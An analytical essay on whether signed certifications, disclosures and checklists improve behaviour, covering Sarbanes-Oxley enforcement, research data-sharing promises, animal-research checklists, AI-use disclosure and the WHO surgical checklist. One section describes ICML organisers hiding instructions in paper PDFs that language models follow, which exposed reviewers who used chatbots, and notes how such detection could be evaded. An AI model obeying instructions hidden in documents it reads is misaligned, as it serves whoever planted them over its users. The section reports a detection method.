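Most of the reports that executives swore to in August 2002 had been public for months, so the oath could prompt them to correct errors but came too late to prevent them. Griffin and Lont noted that it did not lead to the wave of corrections that some had expected. Chuck Hill, an analyst at the research firm Thomson First Call, had predicted this in the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. He thought executives who had stretched the rules would "sign off on last year" and "hope for the best", but might behave better from then on. Researchers had to look at later accounts to test whether behaviour improved.

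### Whether the accounts became more reliable

Researchers cannot observe the true error rate in company accounts, so they look for signs of manipulation. A common one is the number of companies that exactly meet analysts' profit forecasts or narrowly beat them. Some will do so by luck, but if there are more than chance would explain, it suggests that managers who were about to fall slightly short raised reported profit to meet the forecast.

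Mastrolia (2010), in *Propensity To Just Meet or Beat Quarterly Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies became less likely to only just meet or beat forecasts in the second, third and fourth quarters after Sections 302 and 906 came into force. Quarterly reports are useful to study because executives were already signing the annual one. The finding could mean that certification made executives more careful. But investors may also have become suspicious of companies that always hit their targets, or managers may have switched to methods that don't involve false accounting, such as postponing research spending until the next quarter.

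Another sign is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for, and they depend partly on managers' judgment. Unusually large ones may mean managers are shifting profit between periods. After the new rules, abnormal accruals in quarterly reports shrank at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively, but grew at companies that had managed them little.

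Certification may have restrained the worst offenders, but the figures might have looked much the same if it had done nothing. Companies with extreme accruals in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, because part of any extreme figure is luck. For the same reason, companies with unusually small accruals should drift up towards the average, as these did. If certification had improved everyone's accounts, those companies' accounts should not have become worse.

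Lobo and Zhou found that accounts became more conservative after the Act: companies reported lower discretionary accruals and recognised losses faster than gains. Conservative accounts are less likely to mislead investors the way Enron's did. But they are not necessarily more accurate, because an executive who fears prosecution for overstating profits can protect herself by understating them.

All of these studies compare companies before and after 2002, when much else changed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a public board to oversee auditors, stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, required independent audit committees, and made executives repay bonuses after some accounting corrections. Arthur Andersen had just collapsed, share prices had fallen sharply, and journalists were looking for similar frauds. Any of these could have made managers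 more cautious. Section 302 covered every public company at almost the same time, so there was no comparison group of similar American companies whose executives did not have to sign.

Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, looked for such a comparison in India. The Companies Act 2013 made certification of annual accounts mandatory, while certification of quarterly results, they report, remained voluntary. If certification works, annual figures should have improved more than quarterly ones from the same companies.

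The study looked for signs that managers had rounded up profits. A manager whose company earned 297 million rupees might report 301 million, which changes the second digit from nine to zero. If many managers do this, reported profits will have more zeros and fewer nines as second digits than statisticians expect in unmanipulated figures. Among 4,128 listed companies, the second digits of annual profits deviated significantly from the expected pattern in the two years before the Act but not in the two years after it, while those of quarterly profits showed no improvement.

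This design is better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the contrast is doubtful because India's securities regulator has its own rules for listed companies, separate from the Companies Act. Its 2015 listing regulations require the chief executive and finance chief to certify quarterly results when presenting them to the board, as did the earlier listing agreement. That agreement had also required them to certify the annual accounts to the board for years before 2013. So the quarterly figures treated as uncertified seem to have been certified all along, and certification of the annual accounts was not new in 2013.

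Even if the quarterly results had been uncertified, other differences could explain the gap. Auditors fully audit the annual accounts but usually give quarterly results a lighter review, and the 2013 Act also tightened the rules for auditors. The study would also need to test the size of the improvement itself, because a deviation can go from just significant to just insignificant with very little change in the figures.

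### Signatures further down the company

A chief executive can have the managers below her certify their own results before she certifies the company's, a practice called sub-certification. The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2002 that some executives were asking subordinates to certify divisional results for the first time.

Sub-certification could bring out information that would otherwise go unreported. The head of a foreign subsidiary may know that a large customer is about to default, and a form asking about doubtful debts gives her an occasion to report it and a reason not to hide it. Sub-certification also shifts blame, because if the debt later turns out to be worthless, the chief executive can produce the subsidiary head's signed statement that it was sound.

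Lawyers who advise on sub-certification are open about its use as protection, as well as a way to discover problems. Lynn (2022) listed questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether sub-certification could be streamlined to make it more effective and to strengthen the protections they seek from it. But he also asked whether the process was properly integrated with the company's internal controls and what the company would do if somebody refused to sign. A company with no plan for a refusal has probably not thought of sub-certification as a way to discover problems.

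Her subordinates' signatures give a chief executive only limited protection. Lawyers read a 2004 SEC case as a warning that she must do more than collect general assurances from a senior colleague, which gives her a reason to ask what her subordinates relied on when they signed.

There is little direct evidence on which effect dominates. A useful study would compare errors at similar companies with and without sub-certification, or follow what happens after a manager reports a problem on the form. Companies could also check their own files. If 200 managers sign every quarter for five years, they produce 4,000 statements. If none of those lists an exception, either the company has had no accounting problems worth reporting or the managers are signing without looking. Sub-certification is weakest against the kind of fraud that led to the 2002 rules, in which senior finance staff knew the figures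 were false, because people willing to falsify the accounts will presumably sign a form as well.

*The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022) offers some evidence on blame. It examined 410 American companies that announced restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, between 1997 and 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies exempt from Section 404 became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive within a year of a restatement, while companies that had to comply became 26% less likely.

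Pozner and colleagues argue that a strict law protects chief executives at the companies it covers by reassuring outsiders, while exempt companies have to sack somebody to show that they take the problem seriously. They found no such difference between the two groups for finance chiefs, who have more control over the accounts but whose departure attracts less attention. This suggests to them that the sackings were largely for show.

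If this interpretation is right, a law intended to make chief executives more accountable made some of them less accountable. But chief executives in both groups had to certify their accounts, so the result concerns the control rules rather than certification. Larger companies did not have to comply with Section 404 until late 2004, so for much of the period only the law's existence, not compliance with it, could have reassured outsiders. Stricter checking may also have led the larger companies to find and correct more innocent mistakes, for which no board would dismiss a chief executive.

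### Two decades of enforcement

Prosecutors soon tested the criminal penalties against Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth. The case looked ideal because several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty. The government charged Scrushy with about three dozen offences, including false certification, which carried up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. In 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him of all charges.

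Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not blame the certification law, since the whole case had failed and the jury had to work through a 37-page verdict form. One of them, Timothy Hoeffner, called false certification "another variation on the basic charge the CEO committed fraud". That overlap is a serious weakness in Section 906, because a signed statement is supposed to give an enforcer something easier to prove than fraud. The crime requires the signer to have known that the report was false, so prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew about the fraud, and if they could do that they hardly needed the signature.

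Section 302 is more useful because the SEC enforces it through civil cases and doesn't always have to prove knowledge. Marc Steinberg, a law professor, and A.B. Steinberg argue that it covers negligent certification as well as deliberate lies. The lawyer Robert Zito thinks it implies strict liability, so even a careful officer could be liable for a false report. On either view, the SEC can use Section 302 to pursue an executive who signed without checking, which it can't do under fraud law.

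The SEC has hardly ever used that power on its own. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in *Unflexed Muscle*, reviewed more than two decades of enforcement and found that cases against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies, which are among the largest in the country, were "nearly nonexistent". Their summary, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*, gives the main counts:

| SEC enforcement of the certification rule | Number of cases |
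|---|---|
| Cases against chief executives and finance chiefs alleging a violation, 2020–2024 | Fewer than 24 |
| Cases ever brought for negligent certification alone | 0 |
| Cases ever brought for knowing false certification alone | Apparently 1 |
| All SEC enforcement actions of any kind, fiscal year 2023 | 784 |
| All SEC enforcement actions of any kind, fiscal year 2024 | 583 |

In the remaining cases, the SEC typically added the certification claim to a fraud claim it was bringing anyway. Most of the executives worked at small companies. The SEC has settled many claims of negligent certification, but if an executive refuses to settle, it adds a fraud charge. Zito (2020), in *SOX 302 Certifications*, had similarly found from five years of cases that the SEC was reluctant to pursue a false certification unless there was also fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

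A signer's risk may be low, on a rough calculation. The SEC's estimates imply about 6,000 reporting companies. If 2% of them filed a materially false report each year, there would be 600 company-years of false certification in five years, and fewer than 24 cases would put the chance of an SEC certification claim below 4%. In the earlier example of the care model, a $20,000 check was worthwhile to the signer only if the chance of a penalty exceeded 6.7%. That example assumed a $5 million penalty, but a merely negligent executive does not face the $5 million criminal fine. The 2% is a guess, and at 1% the chance would be up to 8%, but the calculation suggests that the certification rule by itself gives executives only a modest financial reason to check.

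### Whether rare punishment can still deter

A defender of the rule could reply that prosecutions may be rare because the threat of prison frightened executives into checking their accounts, leaving few false certifications to punish. Executives did seem frightened in 2002. A Washington lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that some were asking, half-jokingly, whether they could put their assets in a spouse's name.

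The care model supports this reply in one respect. An executive spends her own time on checking, but the company pays for the accountants, lawyers and software. If a check takes only $2,000 worth of her effort and the other figures are unchanged, it is worthwhile for her whenever the chance of a penalty is above about 0.7%. A small risk of prison or ruin may therefore lead an executive to spend a lot of her shareholders' money. The model cannot show whether she will spend it on finding errors or on paperwork that would look good in court.

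The reply is less convincing as an explanation of the SEC's record, because there have been plenty of bad accounts. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted ten SEC actions over accounting and auditing in 2025, about a fifth of the annual average for the previous eight years. That implies an average of around 50 a year, or roughly 250 over five years. Some of those actions were against auditors, and others may have involved no false certification, but the Steinbergs found fewer than 24 certification cases for 2020 to 2024. They call the SEC's restraint "a deliberate policy choice".

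The certification rule may not matter much to an executive who is considering fraud, because she already risks a fraud charge, a shareholder lawsuit and the loss of her job. Signing could have made the most difference to an honest but inattentive executive, whom fraud law does not reach, but the SEC has never brought a separate case against an executive of this kind.

Executives in 2002 could not have known this, and could reasonably have expected many more prosecutions. The improvements that researchers found after the Act might therefore reflect an early scare rather than a lasting change. Researchers could test this by checking whether the improvements faded as the enforcement record became clear, preferably at large companies, where the risk turned out to be lowest.

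The risk has since fallen further. The ten accounting and auditing actions in 2025 were the fewest in nine years. InvestmentNews' *SEC corporate enforcement hits multi-decade low as agency refocuses on fraud* (2026) reported only five new actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the first half of fiscal 2026. Margaret Ryan, then the SEC's enforcement director, said she cared more about the quality and impact of investigations than their number.

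In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's check on internal controls, which would mean relying more on what companies say about themselves. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, the SEC expects about 1,596 companies to become exempt, roughly 60% of those that now need the check. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that management would still have to assess the controls itself.

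Cunningham (2025) had urged Congress to move in this direction, arguing that officers' certifications and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate". Georgiev (2026), a law professor, told the SEC not to adopt the plan in its current form, objecting that it would make limited disclosure and no auditor's check the default for about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis. If the SEC goes ahead, researchers will be able to compare companies that keep the auditor's check with similar ones just below the new threshold, which will rely more on their executives' certifications.

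## Statements and checklists that researchers sign

Many of the statements that researchers sign are much easier to check than a chief executive's certification, which outsiders can rarely verify without a long investigation. If an author promises to share her data on request, anyone can ask for it. If she ticks a box to confirm that her paper explains how she chose which animals to treat, anyone can read the paper to check. Several teams have checked large numbers of papers in these ways, so there are good figures for how often some of the statements were true. There is less evidence on whether the statements improved the research.

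### Promises to share data

In a data availability statement, researchers say where readers can find the data behind a paper or how to ask for it. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined the articles that 333 BioMed Central journals published in January 2019. The journals required a statement, and 3,416 articles had one. The most common kind, in 42% of them, offered the data "on reasonable request". About 11% directed readers to an online repository.

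The team emailed the authors of all 1,792 papers whose statements offered data on request, and sent a reminder to those who did not answer. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), gives the full results:

| Result of the request | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Email bounced | 77 | 4.3% |
| No reply | 1,461 | 81.5% |
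| Author replied but sent no data | 131 | 7.3% |
| Author sent data | 123 | 6.9% |

Five of the 123 data sets were in formats that nobody could reanalyse, which left 118.

Some of the refusals suggest that the statement was already false when the author made it. Fourteen authors said that their patients had not consented to sharing or that an ethics committee had forbidden it, and an editor could have discovered this before publication by asking to see the consent form. Other authors may have meant what they wrote but could no longer share the data. Twelve had lost access to it, usually because they had left the institution or the project, and another had mislaid it. One author asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" Ten asked the team to sign a confidentiality or data-transfer agreement, then stopped replying after the team signed it.

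The request was easy to ignore. It arrived two years after publication, and the team wanted only to see whether authors would share their data, and had no plans to use it. One author declined to prepare files for a study with no interest in their contents. Ten others pointed to an official request portal, which the team chose not to use. A scientist with a specific question might have had more success. But only 254 authors replied, so the figure would have been 14% even if all of them had sent data.

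Most of these promises were not kept, but a journal also needs to know whether authors who promise to share data do so more often than authors who don't. An earlier survey in Gabelica's thesis allows a rough comparison. It covered 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology journals, of which only 24 had a data-sharing statement. Authors sent data for one of those 24 trials (4.2%) and for 23 of the other 595 (3.9%). Twenty-four trials are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the statements.

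*Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 surgical trials from before a major group of medical editors began requiring data-sharing statements with 65 from afterwards. The researchers obtained data for two trials in each group. Only 11 of the later trials had a statement, so many journals were not enforcing the requirement. Five of the 11 offered data on request, but none of the five teams answered.

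Authors seem to keep their word more often when they promise to publish their data than when they promise to share it on request. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) cited a review of 7,750 biomedical papers, in which 9% promised to make all their data public and 3% did so. About one in three kept the promise, compared with one in fifteen for data on request, though the two studies covered different papers.

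David Moher, co-author of *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026), told Times Higher Education that journals should stop accepting promises to share data on request and should confirm access to the data before they accept a paper. An editor can check a repository link in a few seconds, and an author awaiting acceptance has a strong reason to fix a broken one. After publication, the author gains little by answering a stranger's request for data, and Gabelica and colleagues describe no penalty for ignoring it.

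The *Science* family of journals reviewed its own data sharing and found that authors were not routinely sharing the numbers behind their graphs. According to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, the journals planned to strengthen the requirement to share these numbers, starting in 2026.

### Checklists for animal research

Animal experiments tend to exaggerate a treatment's benefits when researchers skip basic precautions. These include assigning animals to groups at random, and blinding, which means that whoever measures the results does not know which animals were treated. The ARRIVE guidelines, which a British research centre published in 2010, list what a report of an animal experiment should contain so that readers can judge whether researchers took such precautions. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting hardly improved.

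Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested whether a compulsory checklist would do better. They randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE into two groups. The journal told authors in one group that their paper could not proceed until they had completed an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where they addressed each item. It handled the other group as usual. The authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors, who did not know which group each paper belonged to, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

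No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts without the checklist and 39.5% with it. Only the description of animal husbandry improved significantly, from 52% of papers to 74%. Husbandry includes food, water and lighting, which an author can usually look up and describe in a sentence. In each group, 19% of papers reported blinding, which can't be added after an experiment is over.

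The checklist may have had other small benefits. The share of papers that said whether the researchers had randomised rose from 29% to 42%, though Hair and colleagues did not test that difference formally. They had decided that only a larger improvement would justify the extra work for authors. The checklist also kept the typical paper in the editorial office for nine days instead of six.

The journal published 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group without a completed checklist, although the email had implied that one was compulsory. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, so it is unclear how many authors made false claims and how many honestly left items blank. In a small study of a similar checklist for clinical trials, the completed form matched the published paper in only one case out of six.

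The *Nature* journals had more success. From May 2013, they required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers, stating whether they had taken certain precautions and where the paper reported this. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* (Macleod and colleagues, 2019) assessed papers from before and after the change, along with papers on similar topics in other journals. It looked for four items that an earlier expert statement singled out: randomisation, blinding, how the researchers chose the number of animals, and whether they excluded any from the analysis.

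Before the change, none of the 203 papers on animal research in the *Nature* journals covered all four items. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16%) did. In the other journals, only one paper did in each period. In the PLOS ONE trial, by contrast, 1.5% of papers without the checklist and 0.9% of papers with it covered a similar set of four items.

### Why the *Nature* checklist worked better

The two studies shared some researchers and used similar scoring methods, so the difference is probably real. The most likely reason is that people at the *Nature* journals acted on the answers. The publisher introduced its checklist as part of a wider campaign that substantially involved editors, who worked with authors to get it completed. At PLOS ONE, an author could return a careless checklist, or none, without consequence.

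A randomised trial that Hair and colleagues cite supports this explanation, finding that manuscripts improved when the journal had someone assess them against reporting guidelines during peer review. Without such an assessment, manuscripts don't seem to improve. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* audited 580 papers in the Journal of Neurophysiology after its publisher had twice updated its instructions to authors. Several poor practices were at least as common as before, and 60% of papers still wrongly used a statistic that makes data look less variable than they are.

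Other differences may also have mattered. The *Nature* checklist had 10 items, compared with ARRIVE's 38 parts. Authors received it at the revision stage, when they were close to publishing in a famous journal, whereas PLOS ONE sent its checklist at submission. The *Nature* study was not a randomised trial. Reporting was already improving slowly in both sets of journals, and Macleod and colleagues could not separate the effect of the form from that of editors and reviewers starting to pay attention. Editors might have achieved as much by checking the papers without asking authors to fill in a form.

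Checking takes a lot of work, which may be why few journals do it. PLOS ONE was receiving about 44,000 submissions a year. For the *Nature* study, a team of 35 trained volunteers took 17 months to score fewer than 900 papers. On some questions they agreed no more often than they would have by chance, which makes those checklist items a poor basis for penalising an author.

### Better reporting and better experiments

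*Nature* used its checklist to ask authors whether they had taken a precaution, so "we did not blind" was an acceptable answer. The table, which covers animal research in the *Nature* journals, separates papers in which the researchers reported taking the precaution from papers in which they mentioned it in any way.

| Precaution | Reported taking it, before | Reported taking it, after | Any mention, before | Any mention, after |
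|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation (with the method) | 2% | 11% | 10% | 68% |
| Blinding | 4% | 23% | 6% | 63% |
| Calculating the sample size in advance | 2% | 15% | 4% | 64% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from authors admitting that they had not taken the precaution. Even the smaller rise in precautions taken probably overstates the change in how scientists worked. All the later papers reached the journals within 18 months of the new policy, and authors completed the checklist only when revising, so most experiments must have been finished or well under way by then. Some authors who now reported blinding had presumably always done it but never thought to write it down.

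The checklist could still have improved later research, because a scientist who has had to write "we did not randomise" in a *Nature* paper may randomise next time. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same laboratories over several years, or check whether their results became easier to reproduce.

An honest admission has some value even if researchers don't change their experiments. Macleod and colleagues argue that readers are ultimately responsible for judging a paper's quality and need this information to do it. A reader who learns that nobody blinded the experiment can trust the result less.

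### Declaring a conflict of interest

People do not always discount a claim enough when they learn of a reason to doubt it. The best evidence comes from experiments on conflicts of interest, where an adviser gains if the person she advises makes a particular choice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observed that virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from such conflicts relies on disclosure. An author who declares that a drug company paid for her study is making the same kind of disclosure.

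Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest. Participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and in some of those cases the estimator was told so. Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed than when it was hidden, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

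The researchers suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who has warned her listener feels freer to pursue her own interest. The other is strategic, as an adviser may inflate her figure because she expects her listener to discount it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments. In one about house prices, advisers again gave much more inflated figures after disclosure.

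In these experiments the advice got worse even though the experimenters made sure every disclosure was true. A journal could therefore verify every conflict-of-interest form it receives and still not know whether the forms make its papers more reliable.

Later tests have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and noted that some experiments found benefits from disclosure, and that feedback, penalties and social norms might soften the harm. They were sceptical of the positive results, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or scientist with a conflict is more likely to be biased without realising it. Cain is not a neutral judge of challenges to his own finding, but the objection is reasonable.

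In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) used the coin-jar task again, but with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make biased advice worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

None of these experiments involved scientific authors. Peer reviewers may catch an exaggerated claim, and an author's reputation depends on more than one estimate. But an author who knows from the start that she will declare her funding might also feel that declaring it is enough. Disclosure may do more good when people can still avoid the conflict, because a researcher who wants to write "none" on the form has a reason to turn the money down.

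### Declaring the use of AI

Journals responded to ChatGPT mostly by requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI use but required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, two allowed it without compulsory disclosure, and the other 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

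He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76, or about one in a thousand, that disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43% in early 2025. They also estimated how much AI-written text the papers contained from statistical signs such as a sudden rise in words that chatbots favour. By that estimate, about 40 papers used AI in early 2025 for each one that disclosed it.

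The estimate is rough. The method works on large groups of papers and can misclassify formulaic prose, or the English of non-native speakers, as a chatbot's. It doesn't separate papers that AI wrote from papers in which it only corrected the grammar. Some authors may have disclosed AI use in a cover letter, as a few journals ask, where He and Bu would not have seen it. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a gap of 40 to one.

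He and Bu's main result is that AI-written text increased just as quickly in journals with a policy as in those without. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. A requirement to disclose AI use still lets authors use it, so there is no particular reason to expect them to use it less. The researchers also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample.

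More seriously, journals' policies on AI use do not seem to have produced much disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so we would expect roughly the same share if the policies made no difference and papers were spread evenly among the journals. With only 76 papers, though, this comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

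An author who weighs only her own interests has little reason to disclose that she used a chatbot. He and Bu suggest that authors worry that editors and reviewers will think less of their work, and that many are unsure how much help they have to declare. If she says nothing, no editor can prove from the text alone that she used one. In the care model, honesty has a downside and the probability of detection is close to zero.

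Some conference organisers have set penalties for failing to disclose. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced that it would reject papers whose authors made extensive use of language models without disclosing it. It also held authors responsible for whatever the model wrote, including invented references. But organisers need a way to tell who used a model if they are to impose the penalty fairly.

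### A promise that the organisers could check

In 2026, the organisers of another machine-learning conference, ICML, found a way to check one kind of AI use by reviewers, the researchers who read submitted papers and advise on whether to accept them. Opinion in the field was divided, so the conference offered two rules. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models at all, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated their preference, and the organisers assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

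The organisers then added instructions to every submitted paper's PDF that were visible to a language model but not to a human reader (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and instructed the model to put both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never write both by accident. In tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time.

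A person checked every match, partly to rule out reviewers who had noticed the trick and written about it. The organisers estimated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged at least one review.

The organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but had used them in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained phrases that indicated language-model use. The heaviest penalty applied to "reciprocal reviewers", whom authors nominate from among themselves in return for having their own paper reviewed. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions.

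The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The conference total includes reviews under Policy B, so the share of Policy A reviews that broke the rule must have been higher. The true number of violations was also higher, because the method mainly caught people who gave the whole PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer. Reviewers could avoid detection by rewording the text or removing the hidden instructions, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

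The promise these reviewers broke was precise about their own conduct, like the most successful oath in the honesty megastudy. They broke it even though they had been free to ask for the looser rule, and ICML had warned that it might reject all the papers of a reviewer who failed in her duties. Some may have forgotten which policy applied to them, or assumed that nobody could tell. The promise may have restrained many other reviewers, but we cannot know how many because the organisers did not report how often reviewers under Policy B used models in ways that Policy A would have banned.

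The promise did make the penalty easier to justify, because the organisers only had to show that someone had used a language model after agreeing not to. They said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether the ban improved the reviews, and some of the deleted ones may have been good.

When the conference rejected a paper, it penalised every author, including those who had broken no promise and had nothing to do with the offending review. One argument for this is that the authors nominate the reviewer, so the penalty gives them a reason to choose somebody reliable and remind her of the rules. But a junior researcher may have little say in whom a senior colleague nominates, and she could lose months of work because of a review she never saw.

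Future conferences may show whether getting caught changes behaviour, but counting the reviewers caught will not be enough. If ICML repeats the test and catches half as many, reviewers may have become more honest, or they may have learned to search the PDF for hidden text. The organisers could tell these explanations apart more easily if they changed the method each year and kept it secret until the reviews were in.

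## The surgical safety checklist

A completed surgical checklist is harder to verify than a journal's checklist, which anyone can compare with the published paper. Each tick refers to what a few people said in a closed room, often while the patient was unconscious. But hospitals count deaths and complications, so researchers can test whether a surgical checklist reduces harm as well as whether staff complete it.

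The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three points in the operation. The table shortens the items listed in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009).

| Pause | When | What the team confirms aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity, consent and operation; allergies; breathing risks; the risk of heavy bleeding |
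| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient and procedure; what might go wrong; whether the patient has had antibiotics in the last hour |
| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The procedure performed; the count of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; concerns about recovery |

A checklist can prompt a nurse to ask whether the patient has had her antibiotics while there is still time to give them. It can also serve as the hospital's record that somebody asked. The record itself cannot help the patient, but it is usually all a health ministry sees, and a nurse can complete it in seconds whether or not anyone stopped to talk.

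The person who completes the checklist often can't vouch for all of it. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Copenhagen hospital where the checklist appears only on a computer screen and only the operating-room nurses may tick it. A nurse therefore has to confirm that the anaesthesia machine has passed its checks and that the surgeon has talked through the difficult steps.

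A British safety agency told all hospitals in England and Wales to adopt the surgical safety checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Hospitals in North America now need to use one for accreditation, according to *Recommendations for surgical safety checklist use in Canadian children’s hospitals*.

### Eight hospitals before and after

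Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it, for up to 30 days in hospital. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients who died or had a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Some of this improvement clearly came from better use of antibiotics. Staff had often given them on the ward, where delays were frequent. Three hospitals moved this step into the operating room, and across all eight hospitals the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 56% to 83%. Surgical-site infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. The checklist also introduced formal team briefings, which none of the hospitals had held before.

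Complications also fell at two hospitals where teams did not become more likely to take all six safety steps that the researchers tracked, which is harder to explain. At one, teams took all six steps in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At the other, the share of operations with all six steps dropped from 67% to 64%, and the complication rate still fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. The briefings may have helped these patients, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out.

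The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals received more than the checklist. The researchers also told each hospital where its care was deficient, helped train its staff and visited it. Staff knew somebody was counting complications, and people often perform better when they know others are watching. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the operating room. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the unobserved teams presumably knew about the study too. It is less likely that the hospitals would have improved anyway, because the study took less than a year.

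### Ontario makes the checklist compulsory

In September 2009, Ontario's health ministry required every hospital operating room in the province to use a three-part checklist, and in July 2010 it introduced public reporting of how often hospitals did so. Hospitals reported their own compliance as 92% to 100%, according to Healthy Debate (2015), a Canadian health magazine.

*Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second. The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. According to MDedge, the researchers said that checklists might improve teamwork, but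 that any such benefits "did not translate into meaningful improvements" in patients' outcomes.

The margin of error in this study includes a fall of up to about 20% in deaths, which would be well worthwhile, and up to about 10% in complications. The results of the first study, in which deaths nearly halved and complications fell by more than a third, are well outside that range.

Surgical complications among children in Ontario also didn't fall after checklists became mandatory. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) examined 28,772 operations at 116 hospitals, comparing a full year before the mandate with a full year after public reporting began. The complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after, although hospitals recorded using the checklist in more than 98% of operations. Only one child died,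 so the study can't show whether checklists prevent deaths.

### Why Ontario's results were different

Critics of the Ontario study said three months was too short. But Haynes and colleagues also collected most of their later data within about three months, starting in the first week of use. The children's study allowed a full year and still found no benefit.

Ontario's patients started at lower risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. In the first study too, the clearest gains were in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But complications there fell by nearly a third, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and one of the four hospitals was Toronto General, in Ontario.

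How researchers counted complications may explain some of the difference. In the first study, a trained data collector at each hospital looked for them, while the Ontario researchers relied on administrative records, which probably missed many. Those omissions would make a real improvement harder to detect, though neither method is likely to miss many deaths.

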